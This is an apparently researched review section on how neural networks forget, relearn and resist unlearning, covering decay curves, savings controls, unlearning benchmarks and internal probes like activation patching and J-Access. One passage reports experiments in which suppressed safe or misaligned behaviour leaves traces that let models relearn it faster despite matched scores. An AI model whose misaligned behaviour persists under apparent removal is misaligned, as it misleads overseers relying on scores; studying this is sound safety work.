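The item-level records of Daga and Ramu support one part of the averaging account, because some items were consistently more fragile than others. Across runs with different random seeds, the rankings of images by fitted decay rate had correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. But those images did not fade exponentially. Among images that the network forgot at least once, a correct one became wrong with a probability of 2% to 5% per pass through the data, and a wrong one became correct again with a probability of 47% to 70%. If f and g are these two probabilities, the share of correct answers settles at

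g/(f + g)

which is between 90% and 97%. An average can therefore sit on a plateau while the items behind it keep changing places. The images stayed in the training data, which would explain the high chance of recovery. Without rehearsal, g would probably be much lower, and so would the plateau.

### When the push weakens with the behavior

A slow tail can also appear with a single fact controlled by a single parameter. Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct token. The gradient on each token's raw score is the model's probability minus the target probability, as in the equation from Huang and colleagues. If the new data never uses the old answer in a given context, the answer's target probability is 0, so the gradient lowering its score equals its current probability p and shrinks as p does.

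Suppose there are two possible answers and z is the log-odds of the old one. Under plain gradient descent,

dz/dt = −k·p = −k/(1 + e^(−z))

where k is proportional to the learning rate. Starting from p = 0.5, where z = 0, the solution satisfies

e^(−z) − z = k·t + 1

After a long time, e^(−z) is much larger than −z, so p is approximately 1/(k·t). The table uses k = 0.1 and compares the result with the average of exponentials from the earlier example. The last column assumes an idealized Adam that keeps lowering the log-odds at the initial rate of 0.05 per step.

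| Step | Plain gradient descent | Average of exponentials | Idealized Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | almost 0 |

From step 100 onward, one fact under a weakening push and a large group of exponentially fading facts give nearly the same curve.

Under plain gradient descent, the log-odds of the behavior have no floor, but each tenfold increase in training eventually lowers them by only about 2.3. The log-probability then falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time, as Chang and colleagues found for facts during pretraining. The match is weak evidence, because their training data did not directly oppose the facts, and mixed decay rates can also produce a roughly straight line on such a plot over a limited range.

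Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a gradient that keeps its direction and shrinks slowly still produces nearly full-size steps. The log-odds then fall steadily, and p falls exponentially.

Real runs should fall between the two columns. With the settings Luo and colleagues used, Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its size over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so a gradient that shrinks faster than that still produces smaller updates for a while. Each weight also affects many other predictions. If their gradients are much larger, they largely determine what Adam divides by, and the push against the old answer again weakens in proportion to p.

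This remaining push does seem to cause the late decline in output, since removing it stopped the decline in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

### Predictions that differ

Under plain gradient descent, cutting the learning rate to a third makes both the fast and slow parts of the curve take three times as long, whichever of the three causes is responsible. Changing the learning rate therefore cannot distinguish these causes from one another, but it can distinguish them from noise-driven drift. The same cut slows that drift ninefold, as it did the loss of features in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

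Curves for single facts are more informative:

| Cause | Curve of one fact | Effect of switching to Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed directions | Fast, then slow, perhaps with a floor | Changes the rates and may erode the floor |
| Averaging | One constant rate, which differs between facts | No fixed prediction |
| Shrinking gradients | Probability falls like 1/t | Tail becomes steeper, up to exponential |

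Another test is to teach the same fact early in one run and late in another, then compare how fast it fades in each when its probability is equal. If shrinking gradients are the whole cause, the rates should match, because they depend only on the fact's current probability. If the fact is stored along directions that decay at different rates, the older copy should fade more slowly, because its fast components have already gone.

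The causes also lead to different predictions about relearning. In the two-answer example, the push toward the correct answer during relearning is k·(1 − p), which is almost at full strength when p is small. Returning to p = 0.5 takes about 31 steps after 100 steps of suppression, 56 after 1,000 and 79 after 10,000. A model that had never learned the fact but started at the same probability would need the same number of steps, so this fast relearning can look like strong retention even though the example contains no hidden trace of the fact.

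When directions decay at different rates, relearning can take fewer steps than learning from scratch, because the parts that survive longest may be the slowest to learn. At step 500, the three-weight model's output is 0.28. If we retrain it on varied examples labeled using its old weights, and w₂ and w₃ both have a curvature of 0.01 in those examples, it needs about 166 steps to bring the output back to 0.9, while a control that starts with all its weights at zero needs about 1,386. If the retraining only repeats the one input on which all three values are 1, the model needs 6 steps and the control needs 7. The number of steps saved therefore depends on the retraining data as well as on what the weights retain.

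If averaging is the only cause, and each fact's score reflects all that remains of it, the amount of retraining saved should differ from fact to fact. Facts that still score well would need little retraining, while those that have fallen to the control's level would be relearned no faster than the control.

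## Relearning speed as a test of what was retained

A model that quickly relearns a lost behavior may have kept part of it. Or it may learn anything similar quickly because its earlier training covered the answer format, vocabulary or topic. Comparing it with a matched control helps separate these explanations.

### Early experiments on savings in networks

Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their addition network on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for another 40. They then retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which had not been in its earlier training. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five.

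Over those five passes, the network did about as well on the threes as on the ones, so much of the early recovery probably came from what it had already learned about addition in general rather than from memory of the ones. The ones had a clear advantage only over the first 25 passes as a whole.

To check that the threes were not harder than the ones, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained new networks on both sets from scratch and found no significant difference. But those networks had not trained on the twos first, and that training might have made one set easier than the other. A matched control would have trained on the twos but never on the ones.

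*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) reports that all the researchers it covers used savings, meaning how much faster a network relearns material than it first learned it, to measure how much the network had really forgotten. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes rats that showed no savings. They learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8, and they switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly, so savings may depend on how the animal first learned the material.

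Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, followed relearning over many rounds. Their image network learned ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Each episode added one question and continued until the network reached 95% accuracy on that question and all the earlier ones. The number of examples needed to bring an old question back to 95% fell roughly as a power law:

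E(n) ≈ c·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of episodes in which the network has trained on the question, and b and c are constants.

From the third question on, new questions also became easier to learn, so part of the fall in examples needed for relearning reflects general improvement. If a question first took 100,000 examples to learn and later takes 20,000 to relearn, the saving by Ebbinghaus's formula is 80%. But if a new question now takes 40,000 examples, the saving relative to learning a new question is 50%.

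Performance on the old questions was still at 95% when each episode began, so the experiment measured how much it takes to keep a skill while learning another, not recovery after a complete loss.

In a separate test, Davidson and Mozer copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on the new question alone. The copy forgot old questions more slowly the more often the network had practiced them. A power law fitted the first half of these forgetting curves better than an exponential, but the exponential predicted the second half slightly better.

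### When the format comes back

Fine-tuning can restore a lost answer by getting the model to answer that type of question again. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama-2-7B model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn the facts about ten of them. Their test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name.

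The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of examples. The first contained other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on chosen text, the first set restored none of them, even though its examples included the missing names. The second set restored some after a few updates without including any of them.

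The model could not have learned the missing names from questions about other authors, so it must have retained them. But unlearning had also suppressed its tendency to answer questions about names. If researchers retrain a model on the missing names themselves, it can recover quickly because it retained them, because it regains that tendency, or both. A control that never learned the names should go through the same unlearning, so that it loses this tendency too.

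Yoon and colleagues also found a problem with an earlier benchmark's conclusion that data on the forgotten topic was best at restoring knowledge. The benchmark tested models after one pass through datasets of different sizes, so models trained on larger datasets received more updates. When models received the same number of updates on each dataset, most of the advantage of same-topic data disappeared.

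### Zhou's three histories

Zhou designed the training to separate memory of a fact from familiarity with its parts. The 576 invented facts covered six relations, such as "element", with eight possible answers for each relation and twelve names for each answer. Zhou discarded any candidate fact for which the original Qwen2.5-1.5B model already ranked the right answer first. The main results come from 192 of the facts, which Zhou had not used to set thresholds.

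The facts had one of three training histories:

| History | First block of statements | Second block of statements |
|---|---|---|
| LEARNED | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| CONTROL | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| WRONG | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

Each block contained five wordings. The CONTROL history gave the model practice with the answer and the sentence format but never linked Myrorak to zoridium. The WRONG history gave it practice naming Myrorak's element, but with the wrong answer. Zhou rotated the facts through the histories across runs, so each comparison was between models with different histories for the same fact.

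Zhou describes LEARNED and CONTROL as matched on exposure to the name, but in this example all ten LEARNED statements mention Myrorak and only five CONTROL statements do. Comparing LEARNED with WRONG helps control for this difference, because all ten WRONG statements also mention Myrorak.

After the stream of unrelated facts, Zhou retrained the model on one fact at a time, starting each run from the same checkpoint with a new optimizer. Each update used two statements of the fact, and the tests used different wordings. If L(u) is the log-odds of the right answer after u updates, the gain is

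g(u) = L(u) − L(0)

Zhou averaged this gain over u = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Calling the average ḡ, the savings for fact i are

sᵢ = ḡᵢ(LEARNED) − ḡᵢ(CONTROL)

and the overall score S is the mean of sᵢ over the 192 facts. Subtracting L(0) keeps a higher starting score from counting directly as faster relearning.

At step 100 of the stream, S averaged 0.177 nats across three random seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and all three 95% confidence intervals were above zero. This means that, on average, the factor by which retraining multiplied the odds of the right answer was about 1.2 times as large in the LEARNED model as in the CONTROL model. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by 16, when both models had learned the answer.

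Separate runs compared all three histories:

| Comparison | Mean savings (nats) | Seeds with an interval above zero |
|---|---|---|
| LEARNED over CONTROL | 0.170 | 2 of 3 |
| LEARNED over WRONG | 0.171 | 3 of 3 |
| WRONG over CONTROL | −0.002 | 0 of 3 |

Practice with the question did not speed up learning of the right answer. But the WRONG model also had to overcome the wrong answer, which could have hidden a small benefit.

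Zhou's other measure is the number of updates it took for the right answer to reach a probability of 0.9 among the eight options. By this measure, the saving was about 0.69 updates, or 18%.

This figure is less reliable than S. It does not subtract the LEARNED model's higher starting point, so it includes that head start as well as any faster learning. Zhou also tested the models after two and four updates but not after three, so the crossing point between those tests is an estimate. The saving is smaller than the two-update gap between tests, and for one seed its confidence interval included zero.

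### Savings as the stream continued

Zhou also measured savings at other points in the stream.

| Stream step | Mean savings (nats) | Seeds with an interval above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.89 | 0 of 3 |
| 25 | −2.72 | 0 of 3 |
| 50 | 0.205 | 3 of 3 |
| 100 | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| 150 | 0.211 | 3 of 3 |
| 250 | 0.177 | 3 of 3 |
| 400 | 0.158 | 2 of 3 |

From step 50 to step 250, savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21. Over the same steps, the difference in log-odds between the LEARNED and CONTROL models fell to its minimum and then roughly tripled. The size of that difference therefore did not predict how much faster the LEARNED model would relearn.

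The negative values at the start show that S does not measure the amount retained. At step 0 the LEARNED model still knew the facts and had little to gain, while the CONTROL model had a lot to gain. The score is informative only when the two models start close together. By step 250 the LEARNED model again had a larger head start, so the score could stay steady even if what it retained changed. With three seeds, Zhou could not rule out a slow decline either.

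The remaining head start could still have distorted the result at step 100, probably by reducing the measured savings, because training pushes less strongly toward a right answer as its probability rises. Zhou's adjustments are consistent with this. Comparing gains at equal starting levels raised the estimates for the three seeds to 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248. A separate regression also estimated positive savings for facts with no head start.

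Both adjustments need enough facts with similar starting levels in the two models, and the regression may extrapolate beyond those facts. They also correct only for differences that the test questions detected.

The experiment used one small model, three seeds and invented facts. Forgetting was only partial, so the experiment does not show whether savings would remain after every behavioral difference had disappeared.

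### Re-exposure after matching the score

Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior in Stage 1, against it in Stage 2, and toward it again in Stage 3, using the same kind of data as in Stage 1. To give the models the same starting score, they began Stage 3 from the Stage 2 checkpoint where the score had returned to its level before Stage 1.

Models with a longer Stage 1 learned faster in Stage 3. This happened with safe responses, misaligned advice, and both positive and negative film reviews. Huang and colleagues call this effect rehearsal priming. Two models with the same safety score, or the same low misalignment rate, can therefore differ in how quickly they relearn the safe or misaligned behavior.

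The scores were matched less closely than the procedure suggests. For safety scores, Huang and colleagues accepted a difference of up to 0.5 percentage points, but they estimated each rate from 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1 to 1.6 points for rates between 10% and 90%. The models could also differ in more than their Stage 1 training, because a longer Stage 1 may have required a longer Stage 2 to undo it.

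Even a perfectly matched score would not mean matched outputs. Huang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token that the models assigned to the Stage 1 text. These are the values for one seed of Gemma-2-2B at the matched checkpoints, with the model before Stage 1 for comparison:

| Steps in Stage 1 | Safe responses | Positive reviews | Misaligned advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 | −3.000 | −2.318 |
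| 128 | −1.152 | −2.893 | −2.080 |
| 512 | −1.064 | −2.881 | −1.925 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | −2.874 | −2.131 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training followed by its reversal, the safety score had returned to its starting level, but each token of the safe responses was still about 40% more likely than before Stage 1, which gave the models a head start on relearning them.

This is possible because a safety score measures how often a model refuses, but not which sentences it uses to refuse. Suppose two models each refuse 20% of harmful requests and otherwise give one of a hundred equally likely harmful answers. The first spreads its refusals evenly over 20 sentences, so each accounts for 5% of them. The second uses the sentence from Stage 1 for half of its refusals and spreads the rest evenly over ten others. If Stage 3 teaches both models that sentence, the simplified alignment equation predicts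 that the second model's score will initially rise about nine times as fast as the first's.

Rehearsal priming is good evidence that earlier training still affects the model after the score has returned to baseline. It is weaker evidence of a hidden trace, because a more sensitive output test could already detect a difference between the models.

### Matching the outputs of a model that never learned

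Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, matched two models on their full output distributions instead of a score. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero.

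As a comparison, they trained a randomly initialized model to copy the oracle in the same way. They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two at every rate. The randomly initialized copy learned it at about the same speed as the oracle.

The copies had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must have come mainly from their weights. An undetected head start is a much less likely explanation here than in the score-matching experiment, although predictions can still differ on some inputs when the divergence is very small.

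The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which might have made it better at learning in general. A second experiment controlled for this by training both models for the same number of steps. One model trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while its oracle trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division. As in the first experiment, after the model copied its oracle, it relearned the missing skills faster than the oracle learned them.

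Lee and colleagues also tested whether damaging the old weights would remove the advantage. They started with a model that had unlearned Korean or the arithmetic, and changed its weights to

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. They then trained the damaged model to reproduce its own earlier outputs. The larger α was, the more slowly the model relearned what it had lost. For Korean, the benefit grew roughly in proportion to α and was noticeable at 0.2. For arithmetic, it became meaningful only from about 0.55.

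The advantage therefore depends on the old weights. But the noise affected the whole network, so the experiment does not show which weights mattered.

### From savings to storage

A network with two weights shows how models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Let the output be

y = u·v·x

Suppose training once set both u and v to 1, and continued training then reduced v to 0 but left u at 1. A control that never learned the behavior has u = 0.1 and v = 0. Both networks output 0 for every input. If we now train them to output 1 when x is 1, the output changes at a rate proportional to

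(u² + v²)·(1 − u·v)

This is 1 for the network that once had the behavior and 0.01 for the control, so relearning starts 100 times as fast.

However, the surviving weight does not record the old answer. The network would learn to output −1 just as quickly, because training left the network more responsive to the input, which speeds up learning of any answer. The relearning speed also does not show which weight survived, because it would be the same if u had fallen to 0 and v had stayed at 1.

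Teaching a different answer to the same question would help distinguish memory of the answer from this general responsiveness. Zhou's WRONG history comes close, since it taught queltrium before testing zoridium. If general responsiveness explained the savings, the WRONG model should have learned faster than the CONTROL model, but it did not. This suggests the savings were specific to the right answer, unless interference from queltrium cancelled a benefit from general responsiveness.

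The Korean experiment lacks a comparison of this kind. A model that has learned Korean might also learn Japanese faster than an English-only model would. If so, part of its advantage in relearning Korean would come from features useful for many languages.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) included a control for related languages in *Lost but not erased*. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then another, imitating children adopted into a country where people speak a different language. In one case, they trained models on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text had fallen to 25.9%. Accuracy was 25.4% when the text-generating part of the network received shuffled audio information, so the models were barely using the German audio.

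The models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it. They also had an advantage over models that had started with a related language. For example, when the lost language was German, the comparison models had learned English before French. This second comparison separates the benefit of having learned the lost language before from the general benefit of knowing a similar one.

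Plantinga and colleagues then tried to locate the source of the relearning advantage within the model. Comparisons of internal activity had shown traces of the lost language mainly in the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. When the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never trained on the lost language, at least a significant part of the advantage disappeared.

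This evidence is much more specific than relearning speed alone, because it connects the advantage to one part of the network. But transplanted layers may also fit the rest of the network poorly, and that mismatch alone could slow learning. Swapping in early layers from another model that had lost the same language would show how much of the slowdown comes from the mismatch. Even if none of it did, the experiment would not show how those layers represent the language, or that they store it without help from later ones.

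A lack of savings is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues' experiments showed that a model that relearns slowly may have lost the old features, or may still have them while its output is strongly suppressed.

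## Whether the plateau or internal traces predict recovery

A relearning test measures how recoverable a lost behavior is, but it requires retraining the model, so researchers have looked for measurements that predict the result in advance. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, because researchers have made hundreds of models unlearn the same material and measured how well some of them recovered it.

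Unlearning differs from passive decay in ways that limit what these studies can show. It trains directly for a low score, usually for only a few passes through the data and with extra training to protect other abilities. Passive decay can continue long enough for random drift to degrade the internal features. Unlearning also targets many facts at once and may block them all in the same way, so that retraining on a few unblocks the rest. Facts that fade during ordinary training don't necessarily share such a block. The studies can therefore test whether models with equally low scores differ in recoverability, but not how often this happens on the plateau of a passive decay curve.

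They do have one advantage. Many include a matched control, a model that trained on everything except the chosen material.

### Equal scores with opposite outcomes

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made language models unlearn research abstracts and code, often in 100 successive rounds, then fine-tuned them briefly to see what returned. They sort the results by whether the loss of accuracy is targeted or general, and by whether retraining reverses it. Before unlearning, their main model, Yi-6B, was 78.9% accurate on the text chosen for unlearning and 65.5% accurate on other text. The table gives an example of each combination, with accuracy before and after retraining.

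| Type of loss | Unlearning method | Forgotten text | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, reversible | Random labels, low learning rate | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% |
| General, irreversible | Random labels, high learning rate | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Targeted, reversible | UNDIAL | 46.5% → 79.5% | 59.4% → 65.1% |
| Targeted, seemingly irreversible | WAGLE | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

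The random-label method trains the model to predict random tokens in place of the right ones. UNDIAL trains it to match its own earlier predictions, but with the right token's score lowered, and WAGLE changes only the most influential weights. The WAGLE model was retrained on unrelated text, while the others were retrained on the forgotten text.

Before retraining, the two random-label models had nearly the same accuracy, but one then recovered completely and the other hardly at all. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to 65.3% even on text that was not in the retraining data. A brief round of fine-tuning could not have taught the model that much from scratch, so most of its general ability must have survived. The rise to 80.8% on the retraining text may be new learning.

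The model that failed to recover could not learn even the text it was retrained on. Here, "irreversible" means that unlearning had broken the network, not that it had removed only the chosen text.

A higher score did not guarantee easier recovery either. One version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6% after unlearning and recovered to 43.6%. Another version, trained with a different unlearning method, scored 0.0% and recovered to 77.2%.

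Output probabilities can also mislead after retraining. Xu and colleagues used a test that uses these probabilities to predict whether a text was in the training data. In one broken model, the test separated forgotten from retained text slightly better than in the original model, but the model's accuracy on the forgotten text was still only 2.1%.

### Recovery without the forgotten material

If a model recovers a behavior while training on something else, the retraining data cannot have taught it directly. Xu and colleagues tested for such recovery in a version of Yi-6B whose accuracy on the forgotten text had fallen to zero. They retrained it on three kinds of text, in amounts measured relative to the size of the forgotten set.

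| Amount of retraining data | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text eventually restored most of the accuracy, raising it to 65.7%. But this model had also lost its general ability, and a model that can predict ordinary text can predict much of an abstract it has never seen. The rise may therefore reflect the return of general ability more than memory of the forgotten text. A control model that had never trained on that text would show how much of the accuracy comes from general ability alone.

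The same results make it harder to judge the WAGLE case, where Xu and colleagues call the loss only "seemingly" irreversible. An equal amount of unrelated text raised the WAGLE model's accuracy by less than 4 points, but that model had kept more of its general ability, so it had less to regain. In the main experiments, 10% of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance, but the WAGLE tests used none of that text.

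*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) included the missing control. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then made them unlearn 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a classifier usually recognizes a typical airplane even if it never trained on that picture. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was around 50%, about the same as for a classifier trained from scratch without them.

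The researchers then fine-tuned both classifiers on the retained pictures alone. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the control stayed at about 50%. The forgotten pictures must still have influenced the weights, although accuracy before this fine-tuning did not show it. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on pictures the classifier had never seen, so reusing the old training data helped.

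One of the methods closely resembles passive decay, because it continues training on the retained pictures with weight decay and never trains against the forgotten ones. Classifiers that forgot this way recovered less than those that forgot through several more direct methods. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, continued training on the retained pictures did not make the classifiers forget at all.

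An earlier test for language models used facts that reveal nothing about one another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn facts such as the years of historical events, retrained them on four-fifths of those facts and tested them on the rest. Any fact recovered this way must already have been in the model. Deeb and Roger measured

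recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods for facts learned in pretraining, but below 35% with two of the three for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning. A rate below 35% may reflect little more than guessing, because a model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining.

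*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports a corrected result for birthdays. With the first version of the dataset, which gave some names two different birthdays, retraining had seemed to recover the facts. The error did not affect the results for pretrained facts.

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model that was certain to have kept the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, even though the first half had not changed since the model learned them. Retraining on some of these birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. A failure to recover would be less informative, because a model that blocked each fact in a different place might also fail to recover, even if it had kept all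 of them.

How a model learned a fact can therefore affect how well it recovers that fact, and you can't tell from a low score how the model learned it. This matters for the studies of internal measures below because many of them use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors that models learn about through fine-tuning.

### How far the network has moved

A simple internal measure is how much the model has changed. Xu and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. They reduced the average activation at layer ℓ to a point p_ℓ in two dimensions, using the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The mean PCA distance is the average movement of these points over all L layers:

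D = (1/L) · Σ ‖p_ℓ(after) − p_ℓ(before)‖₂

In Yi-6B, gradient ascent at two low learning rates moved the activations by an average of 9.6 and 11.5, and both models recovered fully after retraining. A high learning rate moved them by 133.2, and retraining brought accuracy back to only 2.1%. CKA and Fisher information also distinguished this model from the two that recovered.

The distance predicts recovery less well across models and unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the methods in the table, trains a model to disfavor the text it is meant to forget.

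| Model and method | Accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, low rate | 0.0% | 2.6 | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, high rate | 0.0% | 33.9 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO, high rate | 20.6% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, low rate | 0.0% | 31.7 | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent, low rate | 48.4% | 40.4 | 77.0% |

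Llama barely recovered from a distance of about 34, but Yi recovered from 32 and Qwen from 40. Even among the Llama models, the one that moved least recovered only partly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set. The learning rate could also explain the pattern in Yi, since anyone who knew that one run used a much higher rate could have made the same prediction.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured movement in the weights instead:

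d = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖₂

Across about a dozen methods, those that moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better. The classifiers that recovered most easily had hardly moved.

They also mixed the two models' weights in different proportions to look for a barrier, a point partway where accuracy collapses, which would suggest that the models were separate solutions. Classifiers that recovered easily usually had no barrier between them and the original. But a method designed to create a barrier produced a large one without moving the weights far, and its classifiers resisted recovery less well than those from methods that moved the weights further. The distance the weights moved therefore predicted recovery better than the barrier did.

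To test whether distance from the original weights actually makes recovery harder, Siddiqui and colleagues created two methods that increase it. One adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retained pictures, and the other rewards the classifier for moving away from its original weights. Both made recovery much harder than the existing methods did. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it agrees with an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which replacing part of the weights with noise slowed the relearning of Korean and arithmetic. However, the methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so some of the resistance may have come with a loss of general ability.

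How far a network's weights move can't be a general test of what the network retains, because weights can move a long way without changing what it computes. Distance would be a useful predictor only when comparing similar kinds of training.

### Deletion depth

Activation patching tests more directly whether a particular fact survives, by copying activations from one model into another and measuring how the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score from three models: the original, a control that never trained on the facts, and the unlearned model.

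The researchers first give the original model a question with its answer and record the log-probability of the answer's key words. At one layer, they then replace the activations that predict those words with the control's activations. This lowers the log-probability by Δ_c, which shows how much the answer depended on knowledge that the control lacks. They repeat the replacement with activations from the unlearned model, which lowers the log-probability by Δ_u. If Δ_u is small, the original model's later layers can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations, so the knowledge was still there.

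The score for one fact combines the layers at which Δ_c is above 0.05:

depth = Σ Δ_c · r / Σ Δ_c

Here r is Δ_u/Δ_c, limited to between 0 and 1. A depth of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the control. In one example, Δ_c was 1.30 and Δ_u was 0.30 at layer 13, so unlearning had removed about 23% of the knowledge there.

That example concerned an author's genre, "historical fiction". A simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. It gave an erasure score of 0.80, while the depth score was 0.21. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations enough to make the logit lens fail, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

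To validate the depth score, Lee, Kim and Jo compared 30 models that had trained on the facts with 30 that had not. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best output measure, 0.712 for Fisher information and 0.648 for CKA. Fisher information and CKA helped Xu and colleagues recognize a broken network, but they are much worse at showing whether a model has learned particular facts.

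The score has two limitations. At the last layer, activations almost determine the output, so the score partly reflects what the model currently outputs. A network with scrambled activations would also score high, because the original model could not recover the answer from them. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore recommend checking general ability as well.

They also found that the score changed little after one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts, even as the models' written answers recovered. They suggest using the score to predict which models will withstand retraining. But a score can stay stable during retraining without predicting how much the answers will recover, and they did not test whether this one does.

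Depth can vary widely within one model. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", average depth was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, book titles and other answers. Nobody has yet tested whether the facts with the highest depth are the ones that stay lost.

### Reading a lost name from the activations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, made such a forecast with a different measure. They asked unlearned models questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, then checked whether the name could still be read from activations in the middle and later layers.

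Their readout, the Jacobian lens, first uses ordinary text to estimate how a small change in one layer's activations typically affects a later layer. It then applies that average effect to the activations for the question and lists the tokens the result would favor. In symbols,

z = W · Norm(J·h)

where h is the activation, J is the average effect, Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W turns activations into token scores, and z is the resulting list of scores. If any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions examined, the name counts as accessible.

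The researchers included only questions for which the model did not give the name in its output. They then placed each unlearned model on a scale between the control and the original:

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where A is the share of these questions for which the name is accessible. If the share is 50% in the original, 10% in the control and 30% in the unlearned model, J-Access is 0.5.

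Song and colleagues applied this to 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU authors using eight methods. In 85% of them, the names were more accessible than in the control, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median J-Access was 0.69, so a typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the control. The median was 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know.

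Two checks suggest that the readout measured something real. Refitting the lens after unlearning barely changed the results, and models with higher J-Access tended to have lower depth scores (rank correlation −0.72).

### Models are easier to predict than facts

To test whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues measured it in some of the models before retraining them. They fine-tuned each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. They counted a fact as recovered if the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one was less than half the original model's overlap before retraining and at least half afterward. They also retrained the control in the same way and subtracted its recovery rate.

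| Compared with J-Access | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Share of facts recovered, beyond the control | +0.35 |
| The same, adjusted for forgetting score and general ability | +0.33 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, only models that passed the forgetting test | +0.18 |

Models with more internal access tended to recover faster and further. The strongest link was with recovery time, a correlation of −0.70. A model counted as recovered when its average probability for the right answers reached half the original model's. The correlation does not adjust for where each model started, so some models may have recovered faster partly because they started closer to that threshold.

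The evidence on the extent of recovery is weaker but better controlled. Adjusting for the forgetting score and general ability hardly changed the correlation, so J-Access seems to contain information that those output measures don't. A version of J-Access that covered words from the answers as well as names gave a stronger correlation of +0.71 within methods.

The last row matters most for judging plateaus, because it covers only models that already seemed, from their output, to have forgotten. Song and colleagues say only that the trend remains positive. A correlation of 0.18 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 120 models or more. Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the models' recovery ranks. J-Access is therefore at best a weak predictor of how much these models will recover.

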